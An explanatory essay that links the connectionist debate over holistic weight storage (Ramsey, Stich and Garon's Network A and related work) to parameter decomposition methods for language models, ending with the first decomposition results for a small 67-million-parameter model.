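# What a failed parameter decomposition would reveal about holistic weight storage

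## The claim that a network's knowledge is spread over all its weights

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical elements joined by connections of different strengths. A learning procedure repeatedly adjusts these strengths until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples, without anyone writing down the rules it follows. Whatever the network has learned from the examples is stored in the connection strengths. The large language models behind today's chatbots are networks of this kind, with billions of connections.

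In the 1980s, a movement in psychology and philosophy called connectionism used neural networks as models of the mind. Some connectionists concluded that a trained network stores everything it knows in all its connections at once, with no separate part for any single item. This view is called holistic storage, or sometimes "superposed storage". By contrast, a conventional program that keeps a list of facts in effect stores each one separately, like a filing cabinet with a folder for each item.

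Since January 2025, researchers have been publishing methods of parameter decomposition, which try to split a network's weights into parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. If such a method finds separate parts, that is evidence against holistic storage, at least for that network. If it finds none, the conclusion is much less clear, partly because the claim of holistic storage has a weak form and a strong form that are easy to confuse.

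### One small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued for this claim using a network small enough to describe almost completely. Their Network A has 21 units in three layers: 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit's activation raises the next unit's, or lowers it if the weight is negative. Each hidden unit and the output unit also has a bias, a number added to its weighted inputs, whatever they are.

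To run the network, one sets the input units to a string of 0s and 1s. In a typical network of this kind, each hidden unit then takes the value

$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of input unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from that unit to hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is the bias, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, that makes 68 weights and 5 biases. Everything the network knows is in those 73 numbers. (From here on "weights" includes the biases.)

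Training sets the network's weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, finding the right weights for a task is the central goal of connectionist research, and the usual method is an algorithm called backpropagation. It compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats. Ramsey and colleagues trained their network to give an output near 1 for true propositions and near 0 for false ones, stopping when every true proposition gave more than 0.9 and every false one less than 0.1.

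The sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, were all about dogs, cats and fish. Eight input digits coded the animal (11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats, 11110000 for fish) and eight coded the property. A dash in the table marks a combination the authors left out of training.

| Property | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | true | true | – |
| have paws | 00110011 | true | true | – |
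| have fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| have legs | 00111100 | true | – | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | false | – | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | – | false | true |
| have eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | – | – | true |

The trained network got all sixteen right. It also correctly classified two propositions it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

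### Where is "Dogs have fur"?

When the network receives the code for "Dogs have fur", all four hidden units respond to some degree. The paper gives their activations as 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently in hundredths. The code for "Cats have gills" is processed by the same four units and many of the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that many weights take part in every answer and that any one weight helps to encode many propositions. They wrote that "no distinct state or part of the network" stood for a particular proposition and that the network held the information "holistically".

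They contrasted this with the semantic network, an older kind of memory model that psychologists had been using since around 1970. Here "network" means a diagram of labelled nodes and links, in which each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. Erasing one node can remove the proposition that cats have paws and leave everything else as it was. When the model answers a question, the search reaches only some of the nodes, so it makes sense to ask whether "Cats have paws" played any part in a given answer. Often it will have played none. They held that this question makes no sense for Network A.

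Network B was meant to illustrate the contrast with semantic networks. It was trained in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the node added for the extra proposition. But the differences between the weights of Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and none of them corresponded to that proposition.

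Ramsey and colleagues were mainly concerned with belief. Common sense treats beliefs as things a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Common sense also holds that a belief can be active or idle in a particular inference. Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from what he knows about the hotel or from what he knows about the trains, and there is a fact about which he used. Ramsey and colleagues called this combination of assumptions propositional modularity. They argued that if human memory works like Network A, then nothing in the head fits the common notion of a belief, and beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They did not argue that human memory does work like Network A.

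Much of the debate that followed concerned this last step. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, granted that a wide range of networks have no discrete substructure for each proposition, but denied that anything followed about belief. She argued that a state can play a causal role without being a discrete item at the level below. Her example was the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Even if she is right about belief, her reply does not refute the claim about storage, which is the claim that a decomposition method can test.

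### Traces added on top of one another

The idea that many memories share one set of weights predates Network A. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) proposed that each experience leaves a memory trace made of small changes to the weights, and that the traces of different experiences are superimposed in the same weights. One of their worked examples matters a good deal for the question of separate parts.

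The example is a module of eight units, each with a connection to the other seven, so 56 weights, all starting at zero. A pattern is a row of eight pluses and minuses. Write the first one as $p = (+,-,+,-,+,+,-,-)$. The experimenters present it ten times, and each time a learning rule nudges the weights so that the input each unit gets from its neighbours comes closer to the input it gets from outside. The result is simple. All the weights have the same size, and the weight between two units is positive if they have the same sign in the pattern and negative if they differ. The module can now restore the whole pattern from a fragment of it. Next comes a second pattern, $q = (+,+,-,-,-,+,-,+)$, chosen to be as unlike the first as possible. After ten presentations of $q$ the module can restore both, and its weights are the sum of what each pattern would have produced alone:

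$$w_{ij} = c\,(p_i p_j + q_i q_j) \qquad (i \neq j)$$

with $c$ a constant.

Each product in the bracket is $+1$ or $-1$, so the two products either reinforce each other or cancel. Of the 56 connections, 24 have double-strength weights and 32 have weights of zero. Each nonzero weight serves both patterns equally. Someone who inspected the module weight by weight would report what Ramsey and colleagues reported about Network A.

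But the two memories can be separated. Subtracting $c\,q_i q_j$ from every weight restores the module to its state before it learned the second pattern. Each memory has its own component, which is spread across all the weights rather than confined to a subset of them.

The same 56 numbers also divide into two blocks, one linking units 1, 4, 6 and 7 to each other and one linking units 2, 3, 5 and 8, with no connections between the two groups. This division is just as exact as the division into traces, and arguably the one a person looking at the weights would notice first. But both blocks are active whichever pattern comes in, whereas the first trace does nearly all the computation for the first pattern and the second trace does nearly all of it for the second. Finding a part for each memory therefore requires looking at which parts are needed for which pattern, as well as at the weights.

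McClelland and Rumelhart made clear that the tidy sum is a special case. In another simulation they taught a 24-unit module three categories, with dogs and cats resembling each other and bagels resembling neither. The module kept the three categories distinct, but its weights no longer had a simple interpretation, because the size of each one depended on how many other units happened to share the same job. In a third simulation they trained the module on fifty dogs, each a random distortion of one typical dog and each with a different random name. It learned the typical dog well but learned no link between that dog and any name. The weights probably retained little about most of the fifty individual dogs that anyone could have separated out. All three modules shared their weights among many items, but they differed widely in how far one could still separate the items.

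### Van Gelder's definition

In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the essence of a distributed representation is superposition, "multiple contents represented over the same space". In a 1991 paper, he wrote that two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The online textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, from LibreTexts, quotes his example of "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". Superposition is a stricter condition than being spread out. For example, a photograph spreads a face over thousands of dots, but the face isn't superposed with anything because those dots show nothing else.

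Van Gelder also pointed out that superposition comes in degrees. Some resources may serve all the contents and others only a few, and a given resource may serve two contents or two hundred. The amount of superposition one finds also depends on what one counts as a resource and how one measures it. In the eight-unit module, for example, the two memories are completely superposed if single weights count as the resources, but hardly superposed at all if the two traces do.

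We therefore have to examine a particular network to find out how much sharing it has. The same LibreTexts chapter describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out what each hidden unit was doing, and then disabled the units one at a time. Some units had fairly local roles, and the more local a unit's role, the more severe and specific the damage from disabling it. Ordinary training had produced a network that was more distributed in some places than in others.

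The early connectionists also thought the brain kept different kinds of knowledge in different parts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with items sharing weights inside each module. They described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A decomposition that separated a language model's grammar from its geography would have largely fit this view, but one that separated its knowledge of Paris from its knowledge of Rome might not have.

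### Two readings of the claim

Holistic storage, then, can mean two quite different things.

On the shared-weight reading, each weight helps to store many items. Stich (1994) explained superposed storage this way in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, saying that many units and weights each play a role in recognising many patterns.

On the no-parts reading, no way of dividing up the weights gives separate parts for separate items or functions. This covers every possible division, including one into layers that run through all the weights, as in the eight-unit module. The shared-weight reading concerns only the division into individual weights. The eight-unit module completely satisfies the shared-weight reading but is a counterexample to the no-parts reading, so the stronger no-parts reading does not follow from the shared-weight one.

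Networks A and B provide decent evidence for the shared-weight reading, since four hidden units leave hardly any room to store sixteen propositions any other way. But Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion depends on it being senseless to ask whether the stored form of one proposition was active while another's was idle. Shared weights alone do not make that question senseless, since it has a straightforward answer in the eight-unit module, where every working weight is shared. Their conclusion therefore requires the no-parts reading, and their networks provide very little evidence about that.

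The widespread differences between A and B cannot show that the seventeenth proposition lacks a part of its own. Two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights would normally have widespread differences too, so we would expect them between A and B whether or not the seventeenth proposition has its own part.

In the published codes, the first two digits of every property code are 0, except in the code for "have eggs". The two input units that carry those digits are therefore inactive for all sixteen of the original propositions and active only for "Fish have eggs". Eight weights lead from those two units to the hidden layer. Setting all eight to zero in Network B would leave the answers to the other sixteen propositions exactly as they were, since these weights receive zero input for those propositions. Whether the answer about eggs would change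 depends on how far training had come to rely on the eight weights, because the proposition also uses input units that it shares with other propositions. This doesn't show that the fact about eggs is stored in those weights. But they do carry a signal for only one proposition, and the paper presents Network B as proof that no such weights exist.

It is also doubtful that Network A contains sixteen separate things to find. The property codes for scales, fins and gills each contain two 1s, those for fur, paws and legs contain four, and the code for fleas contains six. In the training set, fish have every property whose code has two 1s and lack every property whose code has more, while the reverse holds for dogs and cats. A network that could tell fish from the other animals could use this rule to classify all sixteen propositions correctly, along with "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".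 The table does not prove that the trained network used this rule, but it would explain why the network generalised so well. If it did use the rule, a search for sixteen parts would fail because the network was doing two or three things, not sixteen. This is why the no-parts reading has to cover items *or functions*, since a network could have no part for "Dogs have fur" and still have a part for telling fish from mammals.

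### What should count as a part

The no-parts reading needs one repair before anyone can test it. As it stands, it is too easy to refute. Write the weights of Network B as the weights of Network A plus whatever is left over:

$$W_B = W_A + D$$

Network B can be divided into two parts, Network A and $D$. Removing $D$ leaves Network A, which handles the sixteen old propositions correctly and was never trained on the new one, "Fish have eggs". By that standard, the new proposition has its own part, and so would anything else that could be left out of a second training run.

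This should not impress anyone, because $D$ is mostly the accumulated difference between two training runs and has little to do with eggs. Removing only part of it is also unreliable. Taking away half of $D$ gives a network midway between two that were trained separately, and there is no guarantee that such a network gets anything right. By contrast, the eight-unit module can still restore the first pattern after losing half or all of the second trace.

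That suggests a reasonable standard. A part counts as separate if it can be removed, wholly or partly, alone or with other idle parts, without changing what the network does on inputs that don't need it. The decomposition methods use roughly this kind of test in their search. Under this standard, the claim that a given network has no separate parts becomes substantive and could be true. It also becomes very hard to establish, because there are unlimited ways to write even 73 numbers as a sum of parts, let alone several billion.

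Ramsey and colleagues anticipated at least some of this. They considered the objection that their networks might store propositions in separate parts that a casual look at the weights would miss. They compared this to a word processor, which may scatter the pieces of a sentence over distant memory addresses, although someone who understood the system could still erase only that sentence. They conceded that they had no argument that such a hidden encoding was impossible, and that if somebody discovered one, their own argument "would be seriously undermined". But they held that the bare possibility was no threat unless the critic could give some serious reason to think the hidden parts were there.

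That was a fair answer in 1990, but it was under some pressure by the middle of the decade. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, took the 1990 argument to assume that if the units and connections encoding one item are active, then every other item encoded in them is active too. They built a counterexample, which Egan described as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. A defender could reply that nothing in such a network is really both discrete and distributed. That reply has some force against a hand-built toy, but it would have much less against separate parts found in an ordinary trained network, where nobody had put them in on purpose.

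### The claim today

People still make both claims about language models, often together. *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) states that large language models "do not store facts in explicit locations". That could mean that no single weight holds a fact, which hardly anyone would dispute, or that no part of any kind does. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) more carefully states that there is no simple one-to-one mapping between parameters and pieces of knowledge, which is the shared-weight reading. But the paper calls this "knowledge superposition" and traces it to research on something else.

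That research began with *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). It concerns feature superposition, in which a network's activations represent more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than the activations have dimensions. Both readings of holistic storage are claims about the weights, which stay fixed while the activations change with the input. The eight-unit module shows that weights can be shared without superposition, since it holds only two patterns in eight dimensions.

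Thirty-six years after Network A, researchers are searching for the hidden parts that Ramsey and colleagues left their critics to find. *Paper Summary*, published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a search in a small language model. If the model's weights encode that Paris is the capital of France, it should be possible to remove that knowledge without worsening predictions on text that doesn't require it. The removable knowledge would correspond to an idle node in a semantic network, though a neural network was supposed to have no equivalent. The researchers report finding parts of this general kind and see mounting evidence against the common view that a language model's weights are irreducibly complex.

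Suppose, however, that a method built to find separate parts fails on some other network. The failure has almost no bearing on the shared-weight reading, which could be true whether or not the search succeeds. If the failure supports either reading, it supports the no-parts reading, but a search can find nothing for several reasons. It may have gone wrong even though the parts exist, or it may have had too little computing power or room for too few parts. The network's mechanisms may be real but active on so many inputs that a method looking for rarely needed parts misses them. Or the network may have no separable mechanisms and be what philosophers of science call an integrated system.

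## How parameter decomposition searches for separate parts

Parameter decomposition starts with a network that someone has already trained. The weights stay as they are, and the task is to write them as a sum of parts. There are endless ways to do this, nearly all of them useless, so most of the work lies in deciding what a good sum would look like. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced the latest method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They want parts with four properties:

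- The parts are parameter-faithful: they add up to the network's actual weights.
- They are minimal: any one input needs as few of them as possible.
- They are mechanistically faithful: the parts that an input needs give the right output whichever of the other parts are also present.
- They are simple: each part contains as little machinery as possible.

Each requirement rules out some way of cheating. Without simplicity, for example, the whole network could count as a single part. Sharkey, a co-author of VPD and of both earlier methods, says in an interview (Filan's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*) that this solution adds up correctly and uses only one part at a time, but breaks nothing down. Mechanistic faithfulness is close to the removal test that the difference between Networks A and B would probably fail.

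### A matrix with two parts

The weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Take a network with two input units, two output units, no biases and no squeezing curve. Its weights are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

An input of (1, 1) gives 2 + 1 = 3 at the first output unit and 1 + 2 = 3 at the second. An input of (1, −1) gives 1 and −1. Suppose the network only ever receives these two inputs. Then there is a good way to split it:

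$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\frac32\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{P}+\underbrace{\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q}$$

Given the input (1, 1), part $P$ produces (3, 3) by itself and part $Q$ produces (0, 0). Given (1, −1), $P$ produces (0, 0) and $Q$ produces (1, −1). So deleting all or half of $Q$ doesn't change the answer to (1, 1), and deleting all or half of $P$ doesn't change the answer to (1, −1).

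All four weights belong to both parts. For example, the 1 in the top right-hand corner is the sum of 3/2 from $P$ and -1/2 from $Q$. No weight serves only one of the inputs, yet each input has its own part. As with the eight-unit module, the fact that weights are shared doesn't mean there are no parts.

Splitting $W$ into its two rows would also give two parts that add up to $W$, but both inputs would then need both parts, so minimality favours $P$ and $Q$.

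The right split also depends on the inputs. If the same network received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best parts would be the two columns of $W$, and no weight would belong to both. If inputs could point in any direction, no split would help much. For example, an input of (1, 0) is an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so processing it requires both $P$ and $Q$. The matrix is the same in all three cases, so a claim that a network has no separate parts is incomplete without a specified range of inputs.

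### Subcomponents and the remainder

$P$ and $Q$ are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix measures how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming activations and sends a second pattern to the next layer, scaled by that strength. $P$ computes the sum of the two inputs and sends it equally to both output units. $Q$ computes their difference and sends it to the two units with opposite signs.

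VPD writes every weight matrix in a network as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

$$W^l=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\vec U_c^{\,l}\,(\vec V_c^{\,l})^\top+\Delta^l$$

Here $l$ indexes the matrices, $\vec V_c^{\,l}$ is the direction that subcomponent $c$ reads from, $\vec U_c^{\,l}$ is the direction it writes to, and $\Delta^l$ is the remainder that the subcomponents leave out. Including the remainder makes the sum exact by definition, so the open questions are how large the remainder is and whether the network relies on it.

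The number of subcomponents, $C$, can be larger than the number of rows or columns, which matters when a network has feature superposition. The blog post *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions and still decomposes into five parts, one per feature.

The same post gives two reasons why removing a subcomponent might be harmless on a given input. The activations may contain nothing in the direction the subcomponent reads from, as with $Q$ and the input (1, 1). Or the subcomponent may write something that makes no difference later, for instance because a unit in the next layer stays off either way. Because of this second possibility, finding which parts an input needs requires running the rest of the network as well as examining the matrix.

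Some mechanisms need several subcomponents. If a network represents the time of day as the direction of a clock hand, a mechanism that adds three hours has to rotate the hand, and a rotation in a plane takes two rank-one subcomponents. Researchers can group subcomponents that the network tends to use on the same inputs into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues built a procedure for this but seldom used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

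### Finding out which parts an input needs

A little arithmetic is enough to find which part each input needs in the two-by-two network, but in a large network one would have to try removing parts in every combination. With 100 subcomponents, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, not counting partial removals.

VPD therefore trains a second neural network, the causal importance function, to predict which subcomponents matter to the output of the network under study. It takes in that network's activations and assigns each subcomponent a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should leave the studied network's output unchanged, while 1 means that the output depends on it.

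To check these predictions, the training procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a number called a mask and runs the network with the altered weights. The mask is

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

A subcomponent with $g=1$ always gets a mask of 1, so it stays at full strength. One with $g=0$ can get any mask from 0 to 1, and one with $g=0.3$ can lose up to 70% of its strength. The remainder always has $g=0$, since a good decomposition should never depend on it.

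For random masks, the procedure draws $r$ separately for each subcomponent, uniformly from 0 to 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser starts from some set of $r$ values and repeatedly adjusts them to make the output worse. Random masks test typical combinations and can easily miss a rare one that does great damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random masks alone, an adversarial search could still find masks that made the network's output worse than chance.

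The causal importance function has about 540 million weights, calculated from the dimensions in the paper, while the matrices that the authors decomposed have about 28 million. The masking scheme leaves a network of that size little room to produce good outputs just by choosing clever masks for each input. The function determines which subcomponents must stay, but it doesn't control what happens to the rest, and the output has to remain good whatever happens to them. The authors say that if they had instead trained the network to give good outputs with the importances themselves as masks, almost perfect scores would have been trivial to get and would have shown little.

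### The five penalties

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function together so as to reduce a weighted sum of five penalties:

$$L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2L_{\text{rand}}+\beta_3L_{\text{min}}+\beta_4L_{\text{freq}}+\beta_5L_{\text{rem}}$$

The first two are for mechanistic faithfulness. They have the same form and differ only in whether the masks are adversarial or random:

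$$L_{\text{adv}}\ \text{or}\ L_{\text{rand}}=\frac1B\sum_{x}D\big(f(x;W),\,f(x;W')\big)$$

The sum runs over the $B$ texts $x$ in a training batch. Here $f$ is the network's output, $W$ is the original weights, and $W'$ is the weights with masked subcomponents. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the masked network gives the same probabilities as the original.

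The penalty for minimality is

$$L_{\text{min}}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k}(g_{n,k})^p$$

where $n$ runs over all $N$ text positions in the batch and $k$ runs over all the subcomponents of all the matrices. If every importance were exactly 0 or 1, this would be the active count, the average number of subcomponents in use at one position. For values in between, the exponent $p$ matters. The authors start at $p=2$, where an importance of 0.1 costs only 0.01, and lower it steadily to 0.4, where the same importance costs about 0.4. By the end of training, small importances have become expensive and there is strong pressure to bring them all the way to zero.

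These penalties conflict. If every importance were 1, all the subcomponents would stay in place and the output would be nearly perfect, but the minimality penalty would be very large. Setting every importance to 0 would eliminate that penalty but make the output useless. The researchers set the balance with the coefficients $\beta_1$ to $\beta_5$.

The frequency penalty covers a case that the simplicity requirement misses. Two unrelated rank-one pieces that write in the same direction add up to another rank-one piece, so one subcomponent could contain both. Suppose this subcomponent is used at eight positions, four for each piece. Splitting it leaves the minimality penalty unchanged, since there are eight uses either way. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent used $s$ times is $s\log_2(1+s)$, up to a scaling factor. That comes to about 25 for the combined subcomponent and 19 in total for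 the two separate ones, so splitting lowers the penalty.

The last penalty is the average squared size of the entries in the remainder. It keeps the remainder small, so that little of the network's computation can happen there.

VPD has two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used a great deal of memory because each part was as large as the whole network. The user also had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need, and the method relied on rough estimates of each part's importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD), which replaced the full-sized parts with rank-one subcomponents, and the estimates with a learned causal importance function and random masks. VPD mainly adds the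 adversarial masks and the frequency penalty.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the aim of parameter decomposition with a network that uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. They contend that even if the mechanism involves neurons scattered over several layers, one vector in the space of all the weights holds the fact. This vector is in effect one pattern of weight values across the network.

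### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

Testing so many combinations may seem excessive. If an input needs only a few parts, one could remove all the others at once and see whether the output stays the same.

Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a counterexample. For every data point, they invent a component that gives the right output on that data point, and declare it important there and nowhere else. They then add one more component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, and declare it unimportant everywhere. The components add up to the network's weights, only one is important for each data point, and the output is always right. But the result is a lookup table, which one can build without examining how the network works and which would be useless on a new input.

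The two-by-two network has a lookup table too:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix gives the right answer for (1, 1), the second gives the right answer for (1, −1), and the third is the leftover. On the input (1, 1), the second matrix contributes (1, −1) and the leftover contributes (−1, 1), so they cancel. Removing both of them, or half of each, leaves the answer at (3, 3), which makes them look inactive. But removing only the leftover changes the answer to (4, 2), which shows that both were contributing.

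No such combination exists for $P$ and $Q$, since the idle part contributes nothing at any strength.

A decomposition's success can therefore be spurious, just as its failure can. A decomposition with one part per input can reproduce every output without showing how the network stores what it knows. Citing a decomposition as evidence against the no-parts reading requires showing that it still holds when its parts are removed in many combinations.

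Passing this test also lets explanations be combined. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one text and another set for the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both, though they generally would not with a lookup table.

However, a test can be too strict. Suppose 1,000 idle mechanisms each change an output very slightly, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01, so that together they cancel out. An adversary that can remove any combination could remove all the negative ones, leaving a total of +5, which might well change the answer even though most people would still call those mechanisms idle. When the authors evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ on every text in a batch, so that it has to exploit faults that show up across many inputs. This is also closer to practice, since someone who wanted to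 erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one fixed set of parts and would want the model to behave normally on everything else.

The authors admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition must be, so one that breaks under a strong enough attack has not necessarily failed.

### Would the parts fit?

Parameter decomposition might not work on real networks. If a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions, perhaps it can also run more mechanisms than any sum of parts could keep distinct.

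*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to compress many small networks, or circuits, into one large network, where each neuron is part of many circuits. It concludes that a network can have more features than its activations have dimensions, but cannot have more circuits than it has weights. This is because it takes a certain number of bits to specify what a circuit does, and the weights are the only place to store them.

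The original mathematics contained a mistake, because errors built up too quickly over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it with a slightly different construction and reached much the same conclusion. If the large network has $D$ neurons per layer, each circuit has $d$, and at most $z$ circuits run at a time, then the number of circuits that fit is, up to logarithmic factors, about

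$$T_{\max}\approx\frac{1}{z^2}\,\frac{D^2}{d^2}$$

With $D=1{,}000$, $d=10$ and one circuit running at a time, the large network has room for roughly 10,000 circuits. Each circuit has 100 weights per layer, so together they have a million per layer, as many as the large network. A layer can hold far more features than this if it doesn't compute anything from them, and that number grows exponentially with $D$.

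In this construction, each of the large network's weight matrices is a sum with one term for each circuit. The weights can therefore be a sum of separate parts even when the network is full of feature superposition and every neuron serves many circuits. So superposition and shared neurons alone are not evidence that the weights lack separate parts. For the same reason, requiring the parts to add up to the original weights is less restrictive than it sounds.

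But the construction only shows what is possible. Bushnaq and Mendel warned that real networks probably don't work exactly this way. They added that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the right way for training to produce such circuits. The argument about bits is most convincing when the circuits are unrelated. Circuits with a lot in common could share much of their description and may also be the hardest to separate.

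### A method that assumes modularity

Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" their main assumption, that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same extent. They say a network that used them all equally on every input would not be modular, and nobody could decompose it into separable functional units. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* defends the assumption with the example that predicting the weather and translating Ancient Greek should rely on quite different mechanisms.

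That assumption is plausible for a language model, but it is close to what a defender of the no-parts reading would deny. Could a method that assumes modularity ever provide evidence against modularity?

VPD always returns a set of subcomponents, but a poor result could still be evidence, up to a point, that a network has no separable parts. Similarly, fitting a straight line to measurements always returns a line, but if the points are far from it, the assumption of a linear relationship is doubtful. If VPD were run on a network with no separable parts, a weak minimality penalty would leave nearly every subcomponent important on every input. A strong penalty would lower the importances but make the output worse. No setting would give both few active subcomponents and a good output, whereas at least one setting should do so for a modular network.

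Unlike fitting a straight line, parameter decomposition has no formula that gives the best solution. A poor line fit must be due to the data, but a bad decomposition might be due to the search, because training stops at some point and nobody can be sure that a much better solution wasn't available.

The assumption of modularity also combines two ideas, that a network has separate mechanisms and that most inputs use only some of them. Commenters in the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* pointed out that the first could be true without the second. One author of the paper replied that VPD can find a mechanism that is in use almost everywhere, and had found one that attends to the previous token. But he conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position of every text. A failure of that sort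 would be evidence that the mechanisms are rarely idle, but they could still be separate.

When Filan asked whether networks have a true decomposition for the search to find, Sharkey said he had not made up his mind. There may only be a shortest and simplest description, which people prefer because it is short and simple. If so, saying that a network has no parts means that it has no such description, and whether that is true depends on how one measures simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they lack a principled, general measure.

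### What failure looks like

VPD does not end with a verdict of success or failure. It ends with a set of subcomponents and several measurements of them, and the measurements can be bad in different ways. They also trade off against each other. Researchers can usually lower the active count by raising its penalty, at the cost of a less accurate output, so neither figure means much without the other. The main forms of failure are these:

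- The active count is high. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it, so a decomposition with that many pieces always in use is available for any matrix at all. If inputs need about that many subcomponents, the method has simplified nothing.
- The reconstruction is poor. When the network runs on only the supposedly important subcomponents, or with the others at random strengths, its output differs too much from the original.
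- The decomposition is fragile under adversarial ablation. Its output holds up under random masks, but an optimiser can find a combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal wrecks it.
- The remainder is large, or the network depends on it. Unlike a subcomponent, the remainder can have any rank, so an undivided lump of the network could sit inside it. This is only a failure if the aim was to decompose everything. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, deliberately use a high-rank catch-all component for everything outside the inputs they want to study.
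- The parts are unstable. A second run from a different random start produces different ones. Some differences are harmless: if a mechanism simply copies two numbers, any two perpendicular directions describe it equally well, and both subcomponents are always in use together. It is more worrying if the runs disagree about which larger groups of subcomponents belong together, or about which inputs need them.

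## What the first decomposition of a whole language model found

Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to apply these methods to a whole language model. They used VPD on a small model they had trained themselves and published the results in May 2026. By the measures listed above, the decomposition neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed.

The model has 67 million parameters, whereas a commercial chatbot has billions. It was trained only to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Four layers change this list in turn, and the same matrix converts the result into a probability for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and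 an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The attention part has four weight matrices and the MLP has two, making 24 in total across the four layers.

The researchers decomposed those 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the embedding matrix. The study therefore does not show how more than half of the model's parameters store information.

### How many parts the model uses

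VPD began with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training 9,972 were still in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 of them had an importance above zero, which is 2.1% of those in use. The paper numbers the layers from zero:

| Layer | Subcomponents | Still in use | Active per position | Active share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
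| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

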